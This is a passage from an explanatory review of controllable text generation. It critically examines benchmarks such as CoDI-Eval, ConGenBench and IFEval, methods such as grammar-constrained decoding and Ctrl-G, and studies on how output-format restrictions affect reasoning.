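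The model was worse at counting. When a prompt asked for a set number of words, sentences or paragraphs, the model missed the target 46 percent of the time when the number was five, 78 percent when it was ten and every time when it was twenty, though it often came close. It also followed descriptions of length unreliably, and about a fifth of the texts requested as "long" overlapped in length with those requested as "short".

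Sun, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Controlled Generation Tasks*, compared prompted models with smaller, specially trained ones on ten benchmarks. In their counting test, a model had to complete a sentence with exactly N more words (N from 2 to 10) and end on a given word. ChatGPT wrote the right number of words 41 percent of the time, chose the right last word 74 percent of the time and did both 36 percent of the time. A fine-tuned GPT-2 scored 64, 86 and 60 percent on the same three measures. Adding three worked examples to ChatGPT's prompt lowered its counting score to 37 percent, because the model tended to copy the length of the examples.

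A small model also did better at imitating sentence structure. AESOP, a specially trained model with 140 million parameters, beat ChatGPT on every measure when the task was to paraphrase one sentence using the structure of another. On sentiment, topic and keywords, prompted models were much stronger. The scores for keywords are the share of requested words that appeared in the text:

| Model and prompt | Topic | Sentiment | Keywords |
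|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-LM | 68.9% | 83.7% | 93.2% |
| LLaMA-7B, request only | 45.3% | 58.4% | 83.5% |
| LLaMA-7B, request and examples | 63.5% | 85.1% | 93.0% |
| Alpaca-7B, request only | 58.9% | 78.4% | 91.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, request and examples | 65.2% | 86.9% | 94.8% |
| ChatGPT, request only | 66.4% | 84.5% | 97.3% |
| ChatGPT, request and examples | 88.4% | 90.3% | 98.1% |

Sun and colleagues write that ChatGPT beat Diffusion-LM by a large margin even without examples, but in their figures the margin is large only for topic, and only when ChatGPT was given examples. Without examples, ChatGPT scored slightly below Diffusion-LM for topic. The checker for topic and sentiment was a prompted GPT-3.5 model, so it may have applied some of the same criteria as ChatGPT, for example for what counts as a positive review.

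These prompts also varied little in wording, so its effect went largely untested. To specify a topic, Sun and colleagues always used "Write a sentence about" followed by the topic, and Lu and colleagues tried only a few phrasings of each constraint.

### How CoDI-Eval varies the wording

Chen, Xu and colleagues designed CoDI-Eval, a benchmark published in early 2024, mainly to vary how instructions are worded. They argue that evaluation methods built for discrete control variables do not apply directly to models whose users can word instructions freely, and that a few fixed templates are not enough to solve this. "Please give me a 10-words-long text" and "Produce a text consisting of ten words" are the same request in different words, and a model should handle both.

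The benchmark has six tasks:

| Task | Number of instructions | What the model must do | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 1,000 | Express one of nine sentiments or emotions | Two classifiers |
| Topic | 1,000 | Write about one of 18 topics | One classifier |
| Sentiment and topic | 1,000 | Meet one constraint of each kind | The classifiers above |
| Length | 1,000 | Write exactly, about, at least or at most a number of words, or stay between two numbers | Word count |
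| Keywords | 1,000 | Include given words, leave one out or choose between two | Word matching |
| Toxicity avoidance | 4,060 | Continue 203 risky prefixes without toxic language | Perspective API |

For every task except toxicity avoidance, the researchers wrote 20 seed instructions with a placeholder for the value, such as "{sentiment}". They expanded each set to 100 by showing GPT-3.5-turbo eight seeds at a time and asking for more. The model then rewrote instructions drawn at random from the growing pool. Half the time the researchers assigned it a basic style, such as formal, concise or polite, and a fifth of the time a less common one, such as poetic or sarcastic. Otherwise it could rewrite freely. For sentiment and topic, it could also change the part of speech, turning a request for "a strong feeling of positivity" into "I need some positive text, please".

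Rewriting can change what an instruction asks for, so the researchers read 600 of the rewritten instructions and found that 98.7 percent still described the intended constraint. But a later version of GPT-3.5-turbo was also one of the models tested, and it may have had an advantage on instructions phrased in its own style.

Each instruction in CoDI-Eval still has a discrete variable behind it, a hidden label such as "joy" or "exactly 10" that the checker needs to judge the output. The researchers used placeholders to keep track of these labels. CoDI-Eval therefore moves the variable from the model's input to the checker's, which let its designers reuse classifiers, the Perspective API and prefixes from RealToxicityPrompts.

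Chen, Xu and colleagues tested the classifiers by judging 200 GPT-3.5-turbo responses by hand for each of three tasks. Their judgments matched the classifiers' in 94.5 percent of responses for sentiment, 98.5 percent for topic and 89.5 percent for the two together. IFEval, a benchmark introduced in 2023, avoids classifier errors by using only instructions that a program can check.

### Was it the first?

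Several studies extended controllable text generation to instruction following before CoDI-Eval, so the statement by Chen, Xu and colleagues that it does so "for the first time" is wrong if taken literally. Zhang, Glass and He replaced control labels with commands in October 2022, COGNAC tested GPT-3 and InstructGPT on written constraints that December, and the studies by Lu and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues followed in early 2023. Because of this earlier work, Sun and colleagues were also wrong to claim in October 2023 that they were the first to study the controllability of large language models.

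Chen, Xu and colleagues compare CoDI-Eval with earlier work and credit InstructCTG with natural-language instructions, several tasks and both hard and soft constraints. They find it lacking only in variety of wording. On the Vendi score, which measures how varied a collection is, CoDI-Eval's instructions scored 144.76, compared with 26.62 for Lu and colleagues' prompts and 180.02 for ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The comparison leaves out COGNAC, whose templates and topics combine into more than 100,000 different instructions. But COGNAC tested only one kind of constraint, while CoDI-Eval tested six tasks on about 20 models.

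### Scores for the models of 2023

CoDI-Eval's main score is the share of instructions a model satisfied, with no examples in the prompt. These results for five of the models describe the systems of 2023 and say little about current ones:

| Model | Sentiment | Topic | Both | Length | Keywords | Toxicity avoidance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.6% | 93.5% | 70.2% | 73.8% | 86.2% | 93.6% | 84.8% |
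| GPT-3.5-turbo | 88.0% | 95.1% | 76.1% | 55.0% | 80.1% | 88.7% | 80.5% |
| LLaMA2-13B-chat | 85.9% | 91.4% | 68.6% | 46.8% | 68.3% | 56.7% | 69.6% |
| Vicuna-13B | 84.8% | 92.4% | 64.8% | 41.4% | 58.7% | 20.2% | 60.4% |
| LLaMA-7B (base model) | 53.9% | 60.9% | 26.2% | 25.1% | 43.9% | 5.9% | 36.0% |

The toxicity scores look worse than the models' typical behaviour because a model passes a prefix only if all 20 of its continuations are acceptable. If each continuation had a 92 percent chance of being acceptable, independently of the others, the model would pass only about 19 percent of the prefixes.

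For length, the average hides large differences between the types of request. GPT-3.5-turbo scored as follows:

| Request | Accepted length | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly n words | n | 6% |
| About n words | Within 10% of n | 37% |
| Between two numbers | Anything in the range | 58% |
| At most n words | n or fewer | 76% |
| At least n words | n or more | 98% |

A model can pass "at least 30 words" by writing a long paragraph, even if the number has little effect on its output. The overall score of 55 percent therefore depends on the benchmark's equal mix of the five types. The same model would have scored 6 percent on a test with only exact counts and almost perfectly on one with only minimum lengths.

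The length constraint was harder to meet when it was attached to a real task. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo for news summaries of a given length, using an equal mixture of the same five types, it succeeded 29 percent of the time.

Combining constraints also lowered the scores. GPT-4 met the sentiment constraint in 91.6 percent of its outputs and the topic constraint in 93.5 percent. If the two were independent, it would meet both in about 86 percent of outputs, but it did so in 70.2 percent. By the same calculation, GPT-3.5-turbo would meet both in about 84 percent, but it did so in 76.1 percent.

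This suggests that two constraints interfere with each other, but the checker's verdicts also matched people's less often on the combined task, which makes the scores harder to compare. Even if every disagreement was a text the checker wrongly rejected, and the same rate applied to GPT-4, correcting those errors would raise GPT-4's score to only about 81 percent. Checker error alone therefore probably does not explain the gap.

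The prompts differ too. The sentiment task covers the nine sentiments evenly, while the combined task has 132 instructions for disgust and only 88 for fear. A model asked only for disgust can write about an easy subject, such as spoiled food, but a model asked for disgust about music has to write a less usual text. Part of the gap may therefore come from difficult pairs of sentiment and topic rather than from having to follow two instructions at once. A cleaner test would give the model the same pairs, then remove one of the two constraints and compare the results.

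### What changed in the test

| | Older CTG tests | Tests with written instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the constraint | A label, word list or number outside the prompt | A sentence in the prompt, with a label kept for the checker |
| Input | A short prefix to continue | A request to write a text |
| Object tested | A control method, often on the same language model as its rivals | A whole model, including its training and prompt format |
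| Robustness to paraphrase | Not tested, because a label has only one form | Part of the test if the wording varies |
| Constraints never trained on | Usually need a new label, classifier or rule | The user can state them at once, but the model may not obey |
| Causes of failure | Weak steering, poor training data or a faulty checker | Misreading, inability, disregard or a faulty checker |

Scores are harder to explain when the test compares models rather than control methods. LLaMA2-13B-chat and Vicuna-13B are the same size and score nearly the same on sentiment, yet they are 36 points apart on toxicity avoidance. Chen, Xu and colleagues attribute such gaps to alignment training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. This is plausible, but the two models also differ in other parts of their training, and the benchmark does not test these differences separately. ConGenBench,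 a later benchmark, again compares methods, in this case prompting and decoding-time control.

CoDI-Eval varies the wording of its instructions but reports only one average for each task, which doesn't show whether a model's failures depend on the wording. A model that always obeys nine wordings out of ten and never obeys the tenth would score 90 percent, as would a model that obeys every wording 90 percent of the time. Users could avoid the first model's failures by learning which wording fails, but not the second's. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to test the same constraint in many wordings and report the results for each wording.

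### Misreading, inability and disregard

Suppose the shop asks for its cheerful lamp note of 40 to 60 words and receives a text that breaks a constraint. The model may have misread the request, been unable to carry it out, or disregarded a constraint that it could both interpret and satisfy:

| Cause | What the shop might receive | What would support this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | A flat note about a cheerful customer | Clearer wording or an example fixes the tone |
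| Inability | A cheerful note of 66 words | The model keeps missing the range, however clear the request and however much it trains |
| Disregard | A lively note of 75 words from a model whose training favoured longer answers | The model keeps to 60 words when nothing else in the task favours a longer text |

A checker records only that the note failed. The earlier studies nevertheless contain some evidence for each cause.

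Lu and colleagues' passages about anger look like misreadings. Adding a definition of the style, an example or an explanation improved the ratings, mostly for humour, although they tried this on only seven prompts. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern with LLaMA-7B, a base model. Given only a request, it scored 58.4 percent for sentiment, compared with 78.4 percent for Alpaca, a version tuned on instructions. With examples, LLaMA scored 85.1 percent and Alpaca 86.9 percent. LLaMA could evidently write positive and negative reviews, but not reliably from a request alone. Sun and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning mainly adapts a model to the way people phrase requests and adds little new ability.

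COGNAC allows a rough estimate of how many failures come from misreading the instruction. When CognacGen received the topic and the ban as separate labels, it passed both checks in 36.2 percent of cases on WordNet and 35.8 percent on Wikidata. When it had to extract them from a sentence, it passed 32.4 and 31.8 percent. The two settings used different test examples, so the four-point difference is approximate. Misreading accounts for a small part of the failures, and a larger part came from GPT-2's limited knowledge of who or what belonged to each category. With complete lists from the database, CognacGen's score on Wikidata rose to 73.0 percent.

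Failures at counting are the most likely to reflect a lack of ability. Sun and colleagues doubt that the mismatch between tokens and words explains much of these failures, because many vocabularies mark the tokens that begin a new word. They also point out that a GPT-2 fine-tuned on syllable data reached nearly 90 percent on their syllable-counting task, while ChatGPT's best score was 37 percent. So, for short texts, a much smaller model of the same general kind could learn what ChatGPT lacked.

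It is harder to establish that a model disregarded a constraint. Avoiding politicians in a list of UK citizens requires no counting, and GPT-3's answer named the political offices that William Lamb had held. Two of the three examples were politicians, which made another politician a likely continuation and may have outweighed the ban. But GPT-3 was not tuned to follow instructions, so it may just as well have failed to treat the ban as a request. Missing keywords raise a similar question, since a model can easily write a word that is already in its prompt. *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Constrained Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2023) analyses such failures in open models and proposes a remedy that acts on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. Even with the remedy, the open models included keywords less reliably than the GPT models did.

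Chen, Xu and colleagues tried to determine whether a model that fails an instruction has misread it or is unable to follow it. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on requests for texts of 10 words or 200 words, and its results improved by 20 percent for 10 words but only 1 percent for 200. A model trained many times on a single request should no longer misread it, so they took the small gain at 200 words as a sign of an intrinsic inability.

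The experiment supports that reading for one small model and one very strict target, but not for language models in general. Zhou and colleagues trained a larger model on many more examples, none longer than 60 words, and it still met a target of 100 to 105 words 97 percent of the time. Their target allowed a small error, whereas a text of 201 words fails a request for exactly 200.

The gain at 10 words is also ambiguous. Training on a length request can teach a model what the request means, improve its counting, or make it give length priority over whatever else it would have written. The third effect would reduce disregard, which the experiment did not consider separately. The shop could test for disregard without training by asking the same model for 40 to 60 words on any subject, with no other conditions. If the model regularly succeeds but still writes 75-word lamp notes, neither misreading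 nor a general inability to count explains the failure well.

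## 2024 to 2026: prompting compared with decoding-time control

CoDI-Eval and similar benchmarks compared whole models, so they couldn't show whether prompting controls a given model better than FUDGE or DExperts. *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (Ashok and Póczos, 2024) tested both kinds of control on the same model and concluded that prompting usually works better. Its evidence is strongest for style. Prompting can't guarantee exact form, such as valid JSON or a required phrase, but some methods the paper did not test can.

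### ConGenBench

Ashok and Póczos released ConGenBench, a collection of 17 task datasets and 18 datasets for training and testing constraint classifiers, and ran experiments on part of it. They tested only models with 7 billion parameters. For most tasks, they used only Mistral Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. For the toxicity and sentiment tasks, they also used the base version of Mistral and both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Falcon and MPT.

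Each method produced one output per prompt on six style tasks, with 50 prompts per task (20 for the topic task). Three paid annotators scored each output from 1 to 10 for the requested style and for fluency. The paper's first author also did the tasks, as a human baseline.

The prompts were plain, for example "Continue the text Make the output nontoxic". A second version added two worked examples. The four decoding-time methods were FUDGE, NeuroLogic A\*esque, DExperts and Air-Decoding, a later variant of DExperts. These methods needed texts labeled for the requested style, and no such dataset existed for a style like "exciting". Ashok and Póczos therefore had the model continue thousands of prompts, used GPT-3.5 to label whether each result had the style, and trained a classifier on the labels. This removed the need for human labels, but only because GPT-3.5 could already interpret the constraint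 from a written description.

For Mistral Instruct, the average style scores were:

| Task | Human | Request only | Request and examples | FUDGE | NeuroLogic | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic | 7.92 | 7.86 | 7.72 | 7.35 | 7.48 | 0.43 |
| Positive | 8.04 | 8.11 | 7.69 | 7.49 | 7.53 | 0.51 |
| World news | 7.84 | 7.89 | 7.72 | 7.14 | 7.21 | 0.38 |
| Sensationalist | 7.24 | 7.20 | 7.04 | 7.18 | 6.93 | 0.33 |
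| Exciting | 7.44 | 7.53 | 7.55 | 6.97 | 7.03 | 0.46 |
| Ironic | 7.91 | 7.65 | 7.18 | Not scored | Not scored | 0.61 |

FUDGE and NeuroLogic have no scores for irony because they were too slow. FUDGE took 14 hours to write five stories, and NeuroLogic had not finished one after 24 hours.

For form, Ashok and Póczos set 13 tasks, such as writing a certain number of words or sentences, and checked the outputs by program. They compared only three methods: a plain request, NeuroLogic, and reranking, which generates several candidates and keeps the one with the best constraint score. Reranking nearly always did worst. The first two result columns below come from RealToxicityPrompts, and the last two show the range across all five sets of prompts:

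| Constraint | Request | NeuroLogic | Request, range | NeuroLogic, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 5 words | 12% | 3% | 0–34% | 3–16% |
| Exactly 10 words | 14% | 9% | 8–15% | 5–29% |
| 1 to 10 words | 78% | 8% | 45–88% | 5–37% |
| Exactly 1 sentence | 88% | 50% | 88–100% | 12–75% |
| Exactly 2 sentences | 92% | 100% | 80–98% | 76–100% |
| Exactly 3 sentences | 88% | 96% | 80–88% | 89–100% |
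| Exactly 1 noun | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

### Does prompting really win?

Ashok and Póczos write that prompting consistently beat the decoding-time methods across all tasks, but their tables contain exceptions. NeuroLogic was better than prompting at writing exactly three sentences on all five sets of prompts, and FUDGE scored higher on sensationalism than the prompt with examples.

Some margins are also small. On toxicity, the plain request beat NeuroLogic by 0.38 points, less than the standard deviation of 0.43. The difference could still be real, because an average over 50 outputs varies much less than a single score. If 0.43 is the standard deviation across outputs, the standard error of each average is only about 0.43/√50, or 0.06. But Ashok and Póczos do not say whether the figure refers to outputs or annotators, and they report no significance test for these comparisons.

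The sensationalism scores are hard to interpret for another reason. Mistral Instruct scored 7.08 with no attempt at control and 7.20 with the request, while the human scored 7.24. The annotators apparently saw little difference between a sensationalist continuation and an ordinary one, so matching the human on this task means little. The human baseline also came from only one person, who wrote the worked examples for the prompts and chose the settings for the decoding-time methods.

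The noun result may be a checking error. Every method scored 0 percent on "exactly one noun" and "exactly two verbs" with every set of prompts, and nearly every method scored 100 percent on "no pronouns". A checker that usually failed to recognize nouns, verbs and pronouns would produce this pattern, so the zeros are weak evidence about what the model can do. Ashok and Póczos do not discuss this possibility. The prompts for exact counts were also oddly worded, since the template asked for "between" two numbers even when they were the same.

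The choice of methods limits the conclusion further. Ashok and Póczos left out gradient-based methods such as COLD because of technical difficulties and limited computing power. They also report no test in which a method like FUDGE steered a model that had the constraint in its prompt. Their structural tests did not include a program that counts words and controls the end-of-sequence token, although such a program would meet a word limit every time.

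The results support the narrower conclusion that a one-line request controlled common styles in a 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model at least as well as four decoding-time methods did. The request needed no classifier or extra computation.

*A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* compares ten controlled text generation (CTG) systems with two prompted models, Falcon 40B and Llama 2 70B. It averages scores from three classifiers for sentiment and topic, because a single classifier can favour one system. Most systems did worse than in the papers that introduced them. But the prompted models date from 2023 and are far larger than the GPT-2 models behind most of the CTG systems, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of prompting from that of a better model.

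None of the 2025 and 2026 studies discussed here repeats the ConGenBench design on current models. *IFHierBench* (2026) also describes it as an open question whether the older methods would work on nested constraints, where choosing a format adds rules for its parts, as in a request for a bulleted list with at most ten words in each bullet.

### Guaranteed form

Decoding-time control still has one large practical use, producing output that another program has to read. A shop's website might need the lamp note as JSON with two fields, "note" for the text and "in_stock" for true or false. The website's software may reject the whole reply over a missing bracket that a person could overlook.

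Grammar-constrained decoding prevents such errors. The developer supplies a schema, which lists the fields and the type of value each one takes, and the software converts it into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid text. At each step, a parser works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text. The program then blocks all other tokens, as it would with a banned word list, except that the list changes at every step:

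$$P_{GCD}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \cdot \mathbf{1}[x_{\le t} \text{ can still become valid}]$$

The last factor is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the model has just written "in_stock" and a colon. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, "true" 0.3 and "false" 0.1. The schema doesn't allow "yes", so the program removes it, and the probabilities of "true" and "false" rise to 0.75 and 0.25.

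Text that finishes before the maximum length will fit the schema, but its content can still be wrong. For example, the model may write "true" when the lamp has sold out. A schema also cannot ensure that a note sounds cheerful. *From Instruction to Output* (2026), a review of prompting, similarly describes decoding-level methods as useful for some word and length constraints but inflexible for tone and argument structure.

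### How masking distorts the output

Removing invalid tokens can also make the remaining text worse. In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked Mixtral, an open instruction-tuned model, for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, and it complied about 90 percent of the time. When they imposed a grammar that allows only 00000 and the 16 five-digit strings beginning with 1, the success rate fell to 30 percent, although eight of the allowed strings end in 1.

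The model assigns about equal probability to 0 and 1 as the first digit, and the grammar allows both. But once the model has written 0, the grammar allows only 00000, which breaks the request. Masking therefore makes about half of all attempts fail. The rest of the drop probably comes from the length rule, which stops the string after five digits whether or not the last one is a 1.

*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) isolates the effect of masking by assuming a model that assigns every string the same probability. The grammar allows 17 strings, so 00000 should appear one time in 17, but with masking it appears half the time.

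The correct probability for the next token is

$$Q(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\, c(x_{\le t})$$

where c is the chance that the model, writing freely from this point, would finish with a valid text. FUDGE's classifier estimates the same kind of quantity for style. Grammar-constrained decoding replaces c with 1 whenever it is above zero, so it treats an extremely unlikely valid ending like a near certainty.

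Calculating c exactly would require checking every possible continuation. Park and colleagues instead estimate it from repeated attempts. After their algorithm generates 00000 once, it records that this is the only valid string beginning with 0 and that the model gives it a very low probability. It then lowers the weight of 0 as a first digit in later attempts. With enough attempts, the outputs approach the model's own distribution over valid texts. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that this becomes slow when a text can go wrong in many ways, because the algorithm must find each error separately.

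Another remedy is to train the model to suit the grammar. *GrammarRL* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method that improved on greedy constrained decoding by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks and three model sizes, without slowing generation. Like the control methods of 2016 to 2018, however, it needs training before use.

### Ctrl-G

*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) presents Ctrl-G, which uses a second, much simpler model to estimate the chance that the finished text will satisfy the constraint. This is a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between a fixed number of hidden states and produces a token from each one. It produces poor text by itself, but its probabilities are easy to calculate because its future output depends only on its current hidden state.

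The method has three steps:

1. The developer generates a large sample of texts with the language model and trains the hidden Markov model to imitate them.
2. The user's constraint becomes a finite automaton, like the one that tracks required words in constrained beam search. Automata can also represent word limits, banned words and combinations of conditions.
3. At each step of generation, the program multiplies the language model's probability for each token by the hidden Markov model's estimate that the finished text will satisfy the automaton.

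The program calculates the estimates backwards from the end of the text. Let V_t(z, s) be the chance of success after step t, when the hidden Markov model is in state z and the automaton is in state s. At the last step, this chance is 1 if the automaton is in an accepting state, which means that the constraint holds, and 0 otherwise. For earlier steps,

$$V_t(z, s) = \sum_{z'} \sum_{x} P(z' \mid z)\, P(x \mid z')\, V_{t+1}(z', s_x)$$

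where z' is the next hidden state, x is the next token, and s_x is the state that the automaton reaches from s after reading x. The formula adds up all the ways to succeed from the current position. Tokens that make success impossible get a value of zero, so the output always satisfies the constraint.

The estimates also affect how natural the text sounds. Zhang and colleagues asked for a sentence ending in "in the park". Guidance, a tool that only masks impossible tokens, produced an unrelated fragment and added the phrase at the end, while Ctrl-G wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

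For their main test, they applied Ctrl-G to TULU2, an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, and added a hidden Markov model with about 2 billion. Each system had to continue a story or fill a gap in one. Some tasks required one to three phrases, a length within a given range of up to 32 words, or both. Human raters scored the quality of the text from 1 to 5 without knowing the constraints. An output counted as a full success if it met every constraint and scored above 3. With both kinds of constraint, the results were:

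| System | Continuation: constraints met | Continuation: quality | Continuation: full success | Gap: constraints met | Gap: quality | Gap: full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TULU2, prompt only | 1% | 3.88 | 1% | 3% | 2.74 | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31% | 4.36 | 31% | 10% | 2.31 | 2% |
| GPT-4 | 59% | 4.26 | 57% | 27% | 3.10 | 14% |
| Ctrl-G | 100% | 3.96 | 90% | 100% | 3.59 | 82% |

GPT-4 wrote better continuations than Ctrl-G but broke the constraints in about two out of five. Ctrl-G wrote better text and followed the constraints more often when filling gaps, where the text must also lead into the passage that follows.

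The comparison is not quite fair to GPT-4. Every system generated 128 candidates for each task, and Zhang and colleagues kept the most probable one. A short program could have discarded the candidates that failed the phrase or length requirements. This would probably have improved GPT-4's results a lot, though it still wouldn't have guaranteed that they met the requirements.

Ctrl-G needs no new training when the constraint changes, which removes a major drawback of the older methods. It does need a new hidden Markov model for each language model, and training the one for TULU2 took 5 million sample texts. The extra time per token grows with the size of the automaton. The method also works only for constraints that an automaton can represent, so the shop could use it to enforce "40 to 60 words" and "battery" but would still have to ask for a cheerful tone in the prompt.

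### Do format restrictions harm reasoning?

Many developers now require models to solve a problem and give the answer in JSON. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that this makes models reason less well. On grade-school mathematics problems, asking for a particular JSON schema lowered the average accuracy of GPT-3.5-turbo from 76.0 to 49.3 percent and that of Llama 3 8B from 75.1 to 48.9 percent. The accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash hardly changed. On classification tasks, JSON output often helped, perhaps because it limited the possible answers.

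Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. When asked to join the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5-turbo in JSON mode always put "answer" before "reason". Because the model generates text from left to right, its answer could not draw on the written reasoning.

Errors in parsing the outputs may explain another part of the drop. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy fell the most, from 86.5 to 23.4 percent, but Tam and colleagues also report a 60 percent parsing error rate for its JSON on the same task. They argue that parsing errors are not the main cause overall, because some models lost accuracy with almost no such errors.

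Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, rejected the conclusion entirely. He had an interest in the outcome because he works for .txt, which specializes in structured generation, but he published his code. He found that one of the prompts for structured output included the instruction to "use the tool" but didn't mention JSON or describe the fields. When he gave Llama 3 8B similar prompts in both conditions, the structured version scored slightly higher on all three reasoning tasks, including 77 percent compared with 73 percent on joining letters.

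Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, repeated Kurt's experiment and confirmed the result for Llama 3 8B. With GPT-4o-mini, the format made little difference on two of the tasks. On the third, which involves tracking objects as people swap them, the model scored 92.7 percent in ordinary language and 65.9 percent with an enforced JSON schema when the prompt included three examples. Without examples, the scores were closer, at 95.1 and 89.8 percent. Kurt's result therefore did not extend to every model and task, even with improved prompts.

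These experiments often changed the prompt and the decoding method together. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the two by making the same format request with and without masking. They tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic problems in four formats. The request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format that showed a significant effect, 36 showed one without masking.

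Two of the three researchers had also worked on *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, which attributed distorted output to masking. The two findings are compatible. Masking can distort the output badly when the grammar conflicts with the model's most likely output, but a model prompted for JSON already tends to write valid JSON, so masking changes less.

Three of the four commercial models in the study lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format, and on average they improved slightly. One of the three, GPT-5.4-nano, still lost 59.4 points of accuracy on mathematics when the software used masking to enforce XML, another format for structured data. It lost only 2.7 points when the prompt requested XML without enforcement.

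*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for the open models it tested. Requesting JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while masking lowered it by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. The loss in accuracy evidently depends on the model and the software, so a single average is of little help to developers, who would have to test their own combination.

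Studies agree more on the importance of letting the model reason first. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on hard mathematics problems fell 9 points in JSON mode, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the interface forced it to reply with a function call, a structured message meant for another program, it wrote no reasoning and its accuracy fell to 10 percent. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by having the model answer freely and then convert its answer to the required format.

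### Combining the two approaches

*Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) builds this separation into a single reply. The model reasons in ordinary language, guided only by the prompt, until it writes a trigger token. The program then starts masking tokens to guarantee the format of the part that software has to read.

Activation steering combines a written instruction with a change inside the model. While a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a vector of numbers called activations. A researcher can run the model on many prompts with and without an instruction, such as "be cheerful", and average the difference between the activations. During generation, the program adds this difference to a layer's activations:

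$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here h is the original activations, v is the average difference and α is the steering strength. PPLM also changed a model's internal state, but it had to compute gradients for every token, whereas v stays the same. The method gives users back the numerical control over strength that they lost when they moved to written instructions. It doesn't guarantee that the output will meet the constraint, and too large an α can make the text incoherent.

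The baselines in *SENSESHIFT* (2026), a study of graded sentiment control, include activation steering, prompting and instruction tuning. The study also shows how much such comparisons depend on the prompt. Models did poorly when asked to fill a gap with a sentence of a given sentiment, so the researchers gave them the full text and asked them to replace the existing sentence.

A third combination uses only prompts but adds a program that checks the result. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer*, developed it for requests with many keywords. GPT-3.5 included every keyword in 98 percent of its sentences when the prompt listed three keywords, but in only 13 percent when it listed fifteen. GPT-4 included 58 percent of compound words such as "courthouse", which it often split in two, and 92 percent of other words.

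Changing the temperature or top-p setting made almost no difference. A word's position in the list did matter, and the two GPT models were more likely to use words near the beginning.

In the divide-and-conquer method, a program finds the keywords missing from the first text, the model writes another text with those words, and a final step merges the two. Li and colleagues tested it on recipes that had to mention every ingredient in a list:

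| Model | 5 ingredients | 10 ingredients | 15 ingredients | 15 ingredients, divide and conquer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 90% | 21% | 5% | 98% |
| LLaMA2-13B-chat | 89% | 27% | 17% | 94% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 42% | 54% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 80% | 45% | Not tested |

The smallest model went from almost always failing to almost always succeeding, without any training or access to its probabilities. It could evidently use all the words, but not reliably in one attempt. The improvement requires extra calls to the model, and the scores measure only whether the ingredients appear, not whether the merged recipe makes sense. The method also needs a program that can identify exactly which words are missing, so it suits only hard constraints.

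## 2023 to 2026: checkable instructions as a test and as a training signal

Between 2023 and 2026, researchers used programs that check whether a text follows its instructions both to test language models and to train them. For example, a program that finds the ingredients missing from a recipe can grade the model that wrote the recipe, and the grade can serve as a reward in training.

Researchers wanted a separate score for instruction following because general scores could hide broken constraints, as InstructGPT's preference scores did. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, add that human evaluation is slow, expensive and hard to reproduce. Using a model as the judge costs less, but the reliability of the evaluation then depends on that model. By contrast, a program can check whether a text has more than 400 words by counting them,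 and the result is the same every time.

### IFEval

IFEval, a benchmark built by Zhou and colleagues, uses 25 types of instruction that a program can check. A response may have to include certain words, avoid commas, contain exactly three bullet points or use only lower-case letters. Each of the 541 prompts combines an ordinary task with one to three such instructions. The researchers first attached instructions at random, then used a language model to remove illogical combinations and reword the rest, and finally edited the prompts by hand. Without the rewording, a model could do well by recognizing a single phrasing of each instruction.

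Instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual instructions that a model followed. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts on which it followed every instruction. Both come in a strict and a loose version. The strict check tests the response as written. The loose check also tests it without its bold and italic markers, without its first line, without its last line, and with every combination of these changes, which makes eight versions in all. One passing version is enough:

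$$\text{loose}(y, c) = \max_{t = 1, \ldots, 8} \text{strict}(T_t(y),\, c)$$

Here y is the response, c is the instruction, T_t is one of the eight transformations (including no change), and the strict check returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Under the loose score, an otherwise correct answer still passes if it opens with "Sure, here it is:".

Suppose the shop asks for a lamp note of at most 60 words, without commas, that finishes with the exact phrase "Charge it on Friday." and nothing after it. Two notes that each meet two of the three constraints would score as follows:

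| Response | Instruction-level, strict | Prompt-level, strict | Instruction-level, loose | Prompt-level, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words, correct ending, a comma in a middle line | 67% | 0% | 67% | 0% |
| 50 words, no commas, correct phrase, then a separate line with "Hope this helps!" | 67% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

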